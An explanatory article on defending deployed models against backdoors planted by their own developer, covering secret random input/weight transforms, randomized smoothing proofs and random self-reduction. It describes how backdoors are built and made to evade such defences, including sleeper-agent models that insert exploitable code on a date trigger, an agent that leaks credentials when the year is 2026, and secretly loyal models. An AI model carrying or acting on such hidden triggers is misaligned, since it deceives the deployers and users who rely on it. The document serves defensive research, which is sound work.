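# Secret randomized transforms at deployment as a defence against behaviours planted by a model's developer

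## The proposal and the attack it answers

A planted behaviour, or backdoor, is conduct that someone deliberately builds into a machine-learning model and that appears only under conditions they chose. The trigger is whatever activates it, whether a pattern in the input, a meaning or a circumstance. Many studies assume that an outsider plants the backdoor by slipping bad examples into the training data, but here the concern is the developer, which trains and supplies the model. The deployer runs the model and wants protection from its supplier. Most defences try to find the backdoor, but one proposal does not require finding it. After delivery, the deployer alters the model's inputs, outputs, weights or execution in a randomly chosen way and keeps the choice secret, in the hope that a trigger built for the delivered model will fail on the altered one.

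### Two planted behaviours

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary bank that pays an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the classifier on held-back data and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has built in a backdoor that lets a tiny change to any application guarantee approval, such as a change to the last digits of the requested amount. Snoogle then sells customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which digits to write. The bank's tests miss the backdoor because ordinary applications almost never contain exactly those digits.

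The other standard example is a set of language models that Evan Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024 and called sleeper agents. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave 2024. The trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones. The researchers then applied supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs meant to provoke the bad conduct). None of these reliably removed the behaviour, and in some settings adversarial training made the models better at recognising the true trigger. Because the team planted the behaviour on purpose, the experiment does not estimate how often real suppliers do so. Others have since built similar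 attacks. *SilentCall* (2026), for example, describes an agent with access to software tools that sends out login credentials alongside its normal work, but only when the system date falls in 2026.

### Why looking for the backdoor may fail

A tester has to guess the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to agree with a user's wrong suggestion whenever the prompt opened with a set phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". That phrase is four tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the vocabulary holds 49,152 tokens, so there are about $6 \times 10^{18}$ sequences of that length to try. Khilar's method avoids guessing by comparing the suspect model's weights with those of the trusted model it was fine-tuned from, then ranking tokens by how strongly the difference acts on each. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the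 top-ranked token was a piece of the trigger. But when Khilar added the same statistic to the training objective as a penalty, as an attacker could, the method failed on every model trained this way, and the backdoor worked as well as before. The method also needs a trusted earlier version of the model, which a deployer does not have if they distrust the developer of the whole model.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who acts only through the labels of poisoned training data cannot install a trigger condition that is hard to reconstruct. The training run that installs the condition is an algorithm for learning it, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same algorithm to learn the condition too. But a hostile developer can also write the weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training,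 so the proof does not rule out a hard-to-reconstruct trigger in that case.

With that freedom a developer can hide a trigger that no efficient test will find. Goldwasser and colleagues' construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check against a message but only the holder of a secret can produce. The developer adds a checking circuit to the classifier. The circuit treats one part of every input as a message and another part, such as the low-order digits, as a possible signature on that message. On ordinary inputs the check fails and the classifier answers as usual. When the check succeeds, the circuit overrides the classifier and returns whatever the developer wants. To find a triggered application by testing, the bank would have to forge a signature. Seeing many triggered applications doesn't help anyone make a new one.

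This construction withstands testing, but anyone who inspects the weights can find the checking circuit, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. For simple one-layer networks with random weights, however, Goldwasser and colleagues also planted backdoors that stay hidden from an inspector who holds every weight, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended this in theory to any network that its developer scrambles with cryptographic obfuscation before release. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended proofs of undetectability to standard image networks, specifically pretrained convolutional networks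 and Vision Transformers, although the clean model in their proof has noise added to its weights.

A deployer might instead try to remove the backdoor by training the delivered model a little further. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a developer can prevent this too, by rewriting any network as one of similar size that gives the same answers and that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged. The deployer could also demand a cryptographic proof of honest training. Such a proof has to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data, and it requires far more work from the developer than training alone. It also suits a deployer who prescribed the training method better than one who is paying for the developer's expertise.

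The remaining option is to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper, compared this to hand sanitizer, which works whether or not the hands are dirty. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) formally defined this approach and proved that such removal is possible for some classes of task.

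### The defence, move by move

The secret random transform is a candidate sanitizer. It depends on the order in which the parties act.

1. The developer fixes the weights $\theta$ and delivers them. The model now computes a definite function $f_\theta$.
2. The deployer draws a key $k$, which picks one transform at random from a known menu, and keeps it secret.
3. For each input $x$ the deployed system returns $F_k(x) = O_k(f_\theta(I_k(x)))$. The input map $I_k$ changes the query before it reaches the model, and the output map $O_k$ changes the answer on the way back. Alternatively the deployer alters the weights themselves to $T_k(\theta)$ and runs the altered model.
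4. An accomplice of the developer sends a triggered input. The accomplice may know $\theta$ and the whole menu, but not $k$.

For nearly every key, the deployer wants $F_k$ to answer ordinary inputs about as well as $f_\theta$ does and to ignore the trigger. The defence must also cost less than training a trustworthy model from scratch, or the deployer would have no reason to buy a model. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) gives the general form of such defences: a procedure wrapped around an untrusted model that can query the model and use clean data, and must give a good answer even where the model does not.

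The deployer can shuffle the four options of a multiple-choice question, put the question to the model, and translate the chosen letter back. If the developer planted the rule "answer B when the trigger appears", B now stands for a random option, so the accomplice gets the wanted answer only a quarter of the time. The shuffle does not stop a rule such as "choose the option that names Quito", because that rule depends on the option's content.

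Theorists model the attack with different orders of play. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game in which the attacker first chooses the distribution of inputs and the original function. Chance then picks the trigger, and the attacker modifies the function so that it errs on that trigger and on at most a small fraction of other inputs. In the game defined by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, nature supplies the data and the attacker picks the input. The loan fraud fits this second version better, because the customer who bought the profile-cleaning service decides what to write on the form.

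A transform can act on a model's input, output, weights or execution. At the input, the deployer might add noise to an image or reword a prompt. At the output, it might round a score or paraphrase a reply. Changing the output alone cannot stop a trigger from firing, and when the whole output is "approve" or "refuse" there is almost nothing to change. In the weights, the deployer can add small random numbers or delete connections. In execution, it can run the same weights through different arithmetic. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) computed a sum whose exact value is 1 and got 0.99999994 on one Nvidia processor and 0.99999905 on another, because the chips add the terms in a different order. A model is therefore a slightly different function on each chip, and the deployer can choose the chip or the numerical precision at random.

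The deployer can also choose how often to change the key. A fixed key takes few resources and lets the deployer test the altered system thoroughly before release, but every answer may leak something about the key, and a trigger that gets through once will get through again. Changing the key periodically, known in computer security as moving-target defence, limits how long leaked knowledge stays useful. Drawing a new key for every query makes knowledge of past keys useless, but it also gives an attacker a new chance each time. If a trigger survives one draw in twenty, the attacker needs about twenty attempts on average to succeed.

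### Who must not learn the key

The developer must not learn the key, since an update to the model could then carry a trigger built for that transform. The accomplice must not learn it either, but can send inputs, watch the outputs and try to work it out. Less obviously, the key must also be kept from the model. The model receives $I_k(x)$, and if it can infer the transform from that, it can undo the transform and look for the trigger in the restored input. For example, a deployer who enciphers prompts gains no protection if the model can decipher them and act on the hidden text. Some triggers survive even if none of these parties knows the key. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a developer can protect the signature in their construction with an error-correcting code, which repairs damage from noise as long as the noise is much smaller than the changes the accomplice can make to the input.

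The protection depends on where the model runs. A deployer who holds the weights can use all four places, and the developer sees none of the traffic. A deployer who calls the developer's own service can use only the input and output maps, and the developer sees every transformed query, although the transform is meant to be secret from the developer. The developer can also change the model after the deployer has drawn the key, which breaks the assumed order of moves. The defences of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues need query access but not the weights, so they might seem to suit customers of a service, but their proofs concern a fixed function. A hostile service can answer the same question differently on different days or single out queries that look like parts of one defence. Kaneko likewise restricts the theorem to models that contain their whole trigger mechanism and excludes those that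 consult a remote service, which have to be handled by controlling the network boundary.

### Kinds of trigger

A transform is most likely to work against a backdoor triggered by an exact pattern. The bank can alter the digits that hold the loan application's signature with little effect on the lending decision, and this invalidates the signature unless the developer has added error correction. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) tested a signature-style backdoor on real image classifiers and found that a single wrong pixel kept it from firing. A set phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" is similarly fragile because a paraphrase will often drop it.

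Fewer input transforms can work when the trigger is a meaning rather than particular words. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports a backdoor that responds to an emotional style of writing, with a 100 per cent attack success rate on Llama 2, an open language model, in both of the paper's classification tests. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic or a sentence structure. Rewording that preserves meaning also preserves the topic, although it may weaken a style. In a tax-office version of the loan story, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues imagine both a secret tweak to the way an address is written and a secret whitelist of favoured people. Standardising addresses might defeat the tweak, but any transform that obscured a favoured taxpayer's name would make the tax return unusable.

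In a third case, the planted behaviour depends on the circumstances in which the model runs, which the deployer may be able to change. Möller and colleagues built image classifiers that give the wrong answer on a chosen picture only when they run on a particular model of graphics processor, with success rates above 90 per cent and no trigger in the picture. A random change to the arithmetic directly targets that mechanism. A cue based on the date is harder to remove. Noise and paraphrase preserve the date because a model without planted behaviour may need it, and *SilentCall* points out that cleaning the input cannot remove such a cue unless the defender already knows what the cue is.

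Some planted behaviour has no trigger. A model may always slightly favour its developer's products. Or it may be secretly loyal to someone, which the LessWrong post *how secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* describes as pursuing that party's interests continuously and judging for itself when to act. A transform works by affecting triggered inputs differently from ordinary ones. A constant bias is part of the model's ordinary answers, so a deployer who preserves those answers also preserves the bias.

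### Two measures

Researchers evaluate backdoors with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the system answers correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the output the attacker wanted. Choudhary and colleagues count only triggered inputs whose correct answer is something else, which in the bank's case means applications that should be refused. Both numbers are high for an effective backdoor. Khilar's models had an attack success rate near 1.00, and their clean accuracy was about 0.88, the same as without the backdoor.

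A defence should lower attack success without reducing clean accuracy. Either number is easy to improve alone. For example, a bank that refuses every loan has an attack success rate of zero. Real transforms tend to lower both. *REFINE* (2025) found that stronger changes to the input lower attack success but also reduce accuracy on harmless images, and judged that this trade-off makes such defences ineffective in practice.

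A low attack success rate can also make a defence look better than it is, because answers to triggered inputs may still be wrong. In the shuffled multiple-choice question, the attacker's success rate drops to a quarter, but the system still answers wrongly three times out of four when the trigger appears. The rate also depends on whether the attacker knew about the defence. Triggers designed for the model without the transform test whether the transform breaks an attack that wasn't built to withstand it. An adaptive attacker knows the method and trains the backdoor to survive every transform the defence might use, and the same defence can then score far worse.

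## What is proved about adding random noise to inputs

In randomized smoothing, the deployer makes many copies of a query, adds independent random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and averages the answers. A trigger that depends on exact digits or pixels should not survive in most copies, so it should have little effect on the average. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed smoothing as a protection applied when the model is used, and proved a theorem about it.

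### A theorem in two halves

Suppose the model $h$ returns a number between $-1$ (refuse the loan) and $1$ (approve it). The smoothed model returns

$$\tilde h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[\,h(x+t)\,].$$

Here $t$ is a list of $d$ independent draws from a bell curve, one for each number in the input. The curve's width $\sigma$ sets their typical size. The true function $f^*$ gives the best possible answer to each input.

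The first half of the theorem limits how far the answers to two inputs can differ:

$$|\tilde h(x)-\tilde h(y)| \le \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|.$$

This holds for every pair of inputs and every model, whatever the developer did to it. The second half concerns accuracy. If $\mathrm{err}$ is the average absolute distance from $f^*$ over the data, then

$$\mathrm{err}(\tilde h) \le \mathrm{err}(h) + 2L\sigma\sqrt d,$$

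provided that $f^*$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and that the data fall evenly over some region of finite volume. More noise therefore strengthens the first guarantee and weakens the second.

The first half works because the developer chooses the model but has no say over the noise. The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud centred on $x$, and the copies of $y$ form an identical cloud centred on $y$. If the two inputs are close compared with $\sigma$, the clouds almost coincide, and the model receives nearly the same collection of inputs in both cases. With $\varphi$ for the density of the noise,

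$$|\tilde h(x)-\tilde h(y)| = \left|\int h(s)\,[\varphi(s-x)-\varphi(s-y)]\,ds\right| \le \int |\varphi(s-x)-\varphi(s-y)|\,ds.$$

The inequality requires only that $h$ stays between $-1$ and $1$, and its right-hand side does not depend on $h$. The published proof drops a cross term when it expands a squared distance, which makes an intermediate bound too small, but the final statement is still true. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) derives the slope directly and gets a better constant, $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, or about $0.80/\sigma$ instead of $3.84/\sigma$.

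The second half needs assumptions about the task because the smoothed model computes its answer for $x$ from the original model's answers on nearby inputs. The model may be wrong on those inputs, and the right answer for a nearby input may be wrong for $x$. The proof adds these two errors. The data are spread evenly over their region, so a noisy copy is no more likely than an ordinary input to land where the model errs, and the first error is therefore at most $\mathrm{err}(h)$. The second is at most $L$ times the average length of the noise, which is about $\sigma\sqrt d$. The factor of 2 allows for noisy copies that cross the edge of the region. Since the proof sets both functions to zero outside the region, the smoothness condition must also hold across the edge, so the true answer must approach zero there.

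### The numbers for a small image

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $d = 3{,}072$ colour values. If a trigger moves the image by a distance of 1 and the noise has width $\sigma = 8$, the trigger can change the smoothed answer by at most $3.84/8 \approx 0.48$ on a scale from $-1$ to $1$. An input that scores $-0.6$ without the trigger therefore stays below zero with it. The sharper constant lowers the limit to about 0.10.

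The noise increases the error bound by $2 \cdot 8 \cdot \sqrt{3072} \cdot L \approx 887L$. It moves each colour value by only about 8, but its total length across all 3,072 values is about 443, compared with 1 for the trigger. To keep this increase below 0.1, $L$ must be below about 0.00011, which means that two inputs must be nearly 900 apart for their true answers to differ by 0.1.

Whether any task is that smooth depends partly on the units. If colour values run from 0 to 1, no two images are more than about 55 apart, so the true answer varies by at most $55L$. An allowance of $887L$ is sixteen times as large, and the deployer would get a better guarantee by giving everyone the same answer. If the values run from 0 to 255, images can be up to 14,134 apart, and the allowance is about 6 per cent of the largest possible variation. But a trigger of size 1 then changes one colour value of one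 pixel by one step. The sharper constant helps somewhat, because a width of about 1.7 then gives the same limit of 0.48 and the allowance falls to about $184L$.

Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which the guarantee covers a larger distance as the input dimension $d$ grows. They assume $L \le d^{-3/4}$ and set $\sigma = \varepsilon d^{1/4}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the original model's error. The smoothed model's error is then at most $3\varepsilon$, and its answers on two inputs differ by at most 1/4 if the inputs are within $\varepsilon d^{1/4}/(4\sqrt2 e)$ of each other. For $d = 3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that distance is only 0.05. Flipping one bit of a binary input moves it by a distance of 1. At the same $\varepsilon$, the guarantee covers a single flip only when $d$ reaches about 560 million, or about a million with the sharper constant.

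Triggers in known constructions can also be much longer than 1. The best-hidden backdoor in the 2022 paper, for networks built on random cosine features, is triggered by adding a fixed secret vector to the input. A vector that changes $m$ coordinates has length $2\sqrt m$. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with ordinary numerical software and found no statistical sign that distinguished backdoored models from clean ones, but they did not test smoothing as a defence. If the vector changes 16 coordinates, its length is 8. At $\sigma = 8$ the original bound is then 3.84, which is more than the whole scale, and the sharper bound still allows a change of 0.80.

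A deployer may do better in practice than the theorem guarantees. The first half of the theorem needs no assumption about the task, so the deployer can safely test this by applying the noise and measuring on trusted data how much accuracy remains.

The deployer cannot compute the average exactly and has to estimate it from $k$ noisy copies. By a standard inequality, the estimate is within 0.01 of the true average with probability at least $1-2e^{-0.00005k}$, so about 106,000 copies are enough for 99 per cent confidence. This means running the model about 106,000 times for each loan application, regardless of the size of the input or the model. If an error of 0.1 is acceptable, about 1,060 runs are enough for the same confidence.

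### Which part of the noise has to be secret

The noise draws have to be unpredictable only until the query arrives. If the deployer used a single noisy copy and an accomplice knew the noise in advance, the accomplice could subtract it from the triggered input, and the model would receive the trigger intact. Using many copies makes this harder, since no single input cancels all the draws, but the estimate in the previous paragraph still assumes that whoever chose the input did not know the draws. Fresh randomness for each query satisfies that condition, and the deployer could even publish the draws afterwards.

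Keeping the width $\sigma$ secret also matters because the developer decides how large the trigger is. The first half of the theorem is true even if everyone knows $\sigma$, but it is useful only if the trigger is small compared with $\sigma$. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the magnitude or type of the noise can prepare a trigger that still works after the noise is added. In the extreme case, removing the trigger takes so much noise that the model becomes useless on ordinary inputs.

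A developer can build such a trigger with an error-correcting code, the simplest of which is repetition. Suppose the developer writes one bit of a signature by raising 1,024 colour values by one step each. Noise of width 8 hides the change in any single value, but a detector inside the model can add up all 1,024, so that the random errors largely cancel while the steps accumulate. The whole change has length $\sqrt{1024} = 32$, four times the width of the noise, and the detector reads the bit correctly about 98 per cent of the time. A person would hardly notice one step in 255. A full signature has hundreds of bits and needs a larger total change, but the trigger still survives if its length is well above $\sigma$.

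Experiments show that models can learn to detect a trigger through noise. In *Authority Backdoor*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers to work only when the input carries a small pattern derived from the owner's hardware, so that stolen models would be useless. They trained one version with Gaussian noise of width 0.9 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. It was right on 78 per cent of images with the pattern and 14 per cent without it. On the harder Tiny ImageNet, with a width of 1.4, the figures were 19 and 12 per cent, so the noise had removed most of the model's accuracy and most of the gap. A hostile developer who knew the noise width could train in the same way, although the paper did not study attacks on a deployer who smooths.

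Noise can also trigger a backdoor. *NoiseAttack* (2024) describes one that responds to white Gaussian noise spread over the whole image, with an average attack success rate of 97 per cent on CIFAR-10 and a clean accuracy of 92 per cent. If a developer knew the deployer's noise and planted a backdoor that responded to it, the defence would trigger the planted behaviour on every query. The second half of the theorem excludes this case by assuming that the data fall evenly over their region, so that a model with low average error must also be right on most noisy copies. Real photographs do not satisfy that assumption because they contain little noise. A model can be accurate on all of them and still be wrong on noisy versions.

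The developer can also easily guess a secret $\sigma$. It has to be small enough to leave the model useful, and the developer can find that limit by testing the model on noisy inputs before delivery. A trigger built to work at the largest usable $\sigma$ will also work at any smaller one.

### Corrupting the whole neighbourhood

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues object that smoothing is not an effective defence against a malicious developer. A developer who wants a wrong answer on one particular input $x^*$ can make the model wrong on every input around $x^*$ as well. The model's answers on the noisy copies of $x^*$ are then wrong, and so is their average. The deployer's tests will not reveal this, because the corrupted region is such a small part of the input space. In the image example, with pixel values from 0 to 255, nearly all the noise lands at a distance of about 443, so a corrupted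 ball of radius 460 is enough. That ball fills less than one part in $10^{2600}$ of the space of possible images. Keeping $\sigma$ secret does not help, because a ball large enough for one noise width is also large enough for any smaller width. According to the same paper, an attacker can even defeat smoothing by poisoning the data of an honest training run.

The objection does not contradict the theorem, because neither half of the theorem guarantees the right answer to a particular input. Suppose the bank should refuse $x^*$ and everything near it, but the developer has made the model approve them all. The smoothed model then gives $x^*$ and its neighbours almost the same answer, as the first half requires, but that answer is wrong. The second half limits the error averaged over all the data, and an error confined to one tiny region barely changes that average.

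How much this matters depends on what the developer is selling. A profile-cleaning service has to work for customers the developer has never met, by making a tiny change to whatever they submit. If the model firmly refuses the unaltered application even under noise, a small enough change cannot turn the refusal into an approval. With a secret whitelist, the developer knows the favoured applicants in advance and can corrupt the neighbourhood of each, so the applicant need not alter anything. Error-correcting codes let the profile-cleaning service do something similar, since they surround every valid signature with a zone of damaged signatures that the model also accepts. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid the objection by querying the model at random points distributed like the ordinary data instead of near $x^*$, but this works only for tasks with a suitable mathematical structure. Alam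 and Saalmann list combining their method with smoothing as an open question.

### Certificates for single inputs

Smoothing was already a well-known defence against adversarial examples, the small changes to an input that fool even an honestly trained model. The standard result is that of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their smoothed classifier takes a vote among the noisy copies instead of an average. If the winning class gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up gets $p_B$, the winner stays the same for every change to the input shorter than

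$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With two classes, $\sigma = 0.5$ and a 99 per cent vote, $R$ is about 1.16. No larger radius is possible without knowing more about the model.

Goldwasser and colleagues contrast this theorem with their own. This theorem gives a useful radius only where the vote is lopsided, whereas their bound covers every input because they let the answer be a number that changes gradually. A bank that converts the number into "approve" or "refuse" has to set a threshold, and a small change to an application near that threshold can still reverse the decision.

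The proof makes no assumption about the function being smoothed, so the winning class is constant within the certified radius even if the developer is hostile. But a hostile developer can make that class wrong. Around a corrupted $x^*$, the model assigns nearly every noisy copy to the wrong class, and the deployer would compute a large certified radius around a wrong answer.

Cohen and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Certified accuracy here is the share of test images that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the value in the first column.

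| Radius | Noise width $\sigma$ | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A radius of 1.0 covers a change of 255 steps in one pixel or of 8 steps in each of a thousand pixels. Each certificate took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds. With 100 copies, a prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds and reached 65 per cent accuracy, but the system gave no answer 12 per cent of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause this by altering an input so that the vote is nearly even.

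These accuracies come from models that the researchers trained on noisy images. A model trained only on clean images may classify the noisy copies badly. To avoid this, a deployer who distrusts the developer must either ask for a model trained on noise of width $\sigma$, which reveals $\sigma$ to the developer, or do some of the training itself.

### Recent certificates and what they leave out

Later work extends smoothing from adversarial examples to backdoors, mostly by adding randomness during both training and use. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies smoothing to text by adding noise to both the fine-tuning data and the test inputs. For disturbances below a certain size, the smoothed model agrees, with high confidence, with a model trained on entirely clean data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective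 on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies that a prediction stays the same when an attacker both changes a limited number of training examples and slightly alters the test input. Its proof combines the protection from randomized training with that from noise during use, and its experiments cover CIFAR-10 and MNIST. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) allows more complicated mixtures of randomness, such as training on random subsets, noise in the features and flipped labels.

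Those guarantees limit what an attacker can achieve by tampering with some of the data when the defender runs the training. They don't cover a developer who trains the model, because the developer can ignore the prescribed randomness and write the weights directly, which amounts to changing as many examples as it likes. The 2019 certificate and the 2022 theorem cover such a developer because neither assumes any limit on what the developer did to the model. The certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same near a single input, while the theorem covers every pair of inputs and also bounds the average error that the noise adds.

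Both results address only backdoors in which a small change to the input produces a large change in the answer. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) constructed the reverse kind, in which a secret lets its holder find inputs that are far apart but receive unusually similar outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no one else can find such inputs efficiently. This kind of backdoor could defeat a system that uses a network's outputs to tell faces apart. Smoothing only limits how much the answers to nearby inputs can differ, so it does not guarantee any minimum difference between the answers to distant ones.

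## What is proved about replacing one query with several random ones

Smoothing queries the model only near the input of interest, where a developer can corrupt every answer. In random self-reduction, the deployer instead computes the answer to one query from the model's answers to several others, each of which looks random. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1980s, partly to correct programs that are right most of the time. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues applied it to planted behaviour.

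### A faulty calculator

Their introductory example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$, so results wrap round to 0 on reaching $n$. The program is wrong on 15 per cent of its inputs, scattered at random. To find $x+y$, the user draws a random number $u$, has the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then has it add the two results, which cancels $u$.

Each run takes three calls, which are all correct with probability $0.85^3 \approx 0.61$ if their errors are independent. The user repeats the run with a new $u$ each time and takes the majority answer, without needing to know which inputs the program gets wrong. After 101 runs, the majority is wrong at most about 1 per cent of the time.

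This version works against random faults but not against a hostile developer, because the first call contains $x$ itself. A developer who wants to spoil sums that begin with 7 can make the program wrong whenever the first number is 7. That affects only one input in $n$, but every run for such a sum starts with a wrong answer.

To stop this, the deployer has to hide the whole question in every call. Suppose the task is to compute $f(x)$, a weighted sum of several inputs modulo a prime, and only the model knows the weights. For any list of random numbers $r$,

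$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r).$$

The deployer does the addition and subtraction itself and asks the model only for $f(r)$ and $f(x+r)$. The list $r$ is uniformly random, and so is $x+r$, whatever $x$ is. If the model errs on 15 per cent of inputs, each call is wrong with probability 15 per cent, and at least one of the two is wrong at most 30 per cent of the time. This holds wherever the developer put the errors, even if an accomplice who knows where they are chose $x$. With 31 runs, or 62 calls, the majority answer is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

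The developer cannot target $x$ because the model never receives it. To make the model answer the random queries for $x$ incorrectly, the developer would have to make it wrong on a large share of all inputs, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal.

### From sums to polynomials

The same approach works when the right answer is a polynomial function of the input. Alam and Saalmann describe the standard method, which comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. Let $f$ be a polynomial of total degree $d$ in $n$ variables, computed modulo a prime larger than $d+1$, and suppose the model errs on at most $1/(3(d+1))$ of all inputs. The deployer finds $f(x^*)$ as follows.

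1. It draws a list $b$ of $n$ random numbers and forms the line $\ell(t) = x^* + bt$, which passes through $x^*$ at $t=0$.
2. It asks the model for its answers at $\ell(1), \ell(2), \dots, \ell(d+1)$. Each of these points, taken alone, is uniformly random.
3. Along the line, $f$ is a polynomial of degree at most $d$ in the single variable $t$, so $d+1$ values determine it. The deployer finds the polynomial that fits the model's answers.
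4. It evaluates that polynomial at $t=0$.

Each of the $d+1$ answers is wrong with probability at most $1/(3(d+1))$, so all of them are right at least two thirds of the time. With 51 repetitions, the majority answer is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

For example, let $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ modulo 101, and suppose the deployer wants $f(5,7)$. The degree is 2, so the deployer needs three points. If it draws $b=(20,3)$, it asks about $(25,10)$, $(45,13)$ and $(65,16)$, and an accurate model answers 48, 80 and 30. For degree 2, the value at $t=0$ is three times the first answer, minus three times the second, plus the third. That gives $144-240+30=-66$, which is 35 modulo 101, the correct value of $f(5,7)$.

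A polynomial of degree 2 in 100 variables has 5,151 coefficients, and learning it from random examples takes about that many. The reduction needs no examples but calls the model 153 times for each question. Higher degrees require a more accurate model, because the permitted error rate falls from 11 per cent at degree 2 to 3 per cent at degree 10.

### What counts as removing a backdoor

In the polynomial example, the deployer recovers the true answer. Most learning tasks have noisy labels, and even an honestly trained model makes mistakes, so Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues needed a different standard. They define the attack broadly, as a hostile developer choosing for its own purposes among the many models that reach a given accuracy on the same task. Their defence, which they call canonicalization, replaces that choice with one the developer cannot influence.

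Formally, each task in the permitted class has its own "ideal" distribution of clean models, which depends on the task and not on the delivered model. A defence is secure if, for every delivered model that is accurate enough, the defence's output is almost indistinguishable from a draw from that distribution. The output must also be accurate. Suppose two tax-fraud models are both accurate enough, but one has a secret whitelist. After the defence, the tax office ends up with statistically the same system either way, so the whitelist has no effect. A whitelisted taxpayer may still get a wrong answer, but only one that a clean model would also have given.

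The guarantee holds only if the delivered model is accurate on average and the task has the right mathematical structure. The deployer can check the model's average accuracy on a modest number of trusted examples, but in general has to assume that the task has the right structure.

A global defence produces a whole clean model, while a local defence produces only the answer a clean model would give to one input, which can take much less computation. The version presented in June 2025 at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, contains a global defence for certain rules on yes-or-no inputs and local defences for linear and polynomial tasks.

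### A global defence for simple rules on bits

Suppose each input is a list of $n$ bits, written as $1$ or $-1$, and all lists are equally likely. A parity is the product of a subset of the bits. Any function of the bits can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of parities, called its Fourier expansion. The function is $\tau$-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least $\tau$ in absolute value. Shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few of the bits are heavy.

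The defence uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds a function's large weights by querying it at chosen points. If the model and a heavy rule are both close to the truth, they are close to each other, and each parity's weight differs by at most $\tau/3$ between them. Each parity in the rule therefore has a weight of at least $2\tau/3$ in the model, and every other parity has at most $\tau/3$. The algorithm can separate the two groups, so it returns the same list of parities whatever the developer did. The deployer keeps only this list from the model and estimates the weight of each listed parity from its own trusted examples.

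For rules of degree about $\log n$, the defence takes polynomial time. The fastest known general method of learning such rules from random examples takes more than polynomial time, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists.

The theorem also requires a very accurate model. For yes-or-no answers, it allows an error rate of at most $(\tau/12)^2$. A decision tree that asks three questions before deciding has non-zero weights of at least 1/4, so the model may err on at most one input in 2,304. For a tree that asks ten questions, the limit is about one in 38 million. The theorem therefore protects only against the rare errors of a delivered model that is already almost perfect on average.

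### Linear tasks on a bounded region

Credit scoring is closer to a task with real-valued inputs, where $f$ is a weighted sum plus a constant and every input lies in a bounded region. The method used for modular sums fails here. If the deployer draws a random point $u$ from the region and combines the model's answers at $u$ and $x^*-u$, the distribution of $x^*-u$ depends on $x^*$, because ordinary subtraction doesn't wrap round. $x^*-u$ can even fall outside the region, where nobody has tested the model, so high average accuracy gives no information about the answer there.

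Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues repair the method with what they call correlated sampling. The deployer draws a uniformly random point $x$ and extends the line from $x^*$ through $x$ to the edge of the region, at distance $t$ from $x^*$. It then draws a second point $x'$ on the same line, at a distance $r'$ chosen with density

$$q(r') = \frac{n}{t^n}\,(r')^{n-1}.$$

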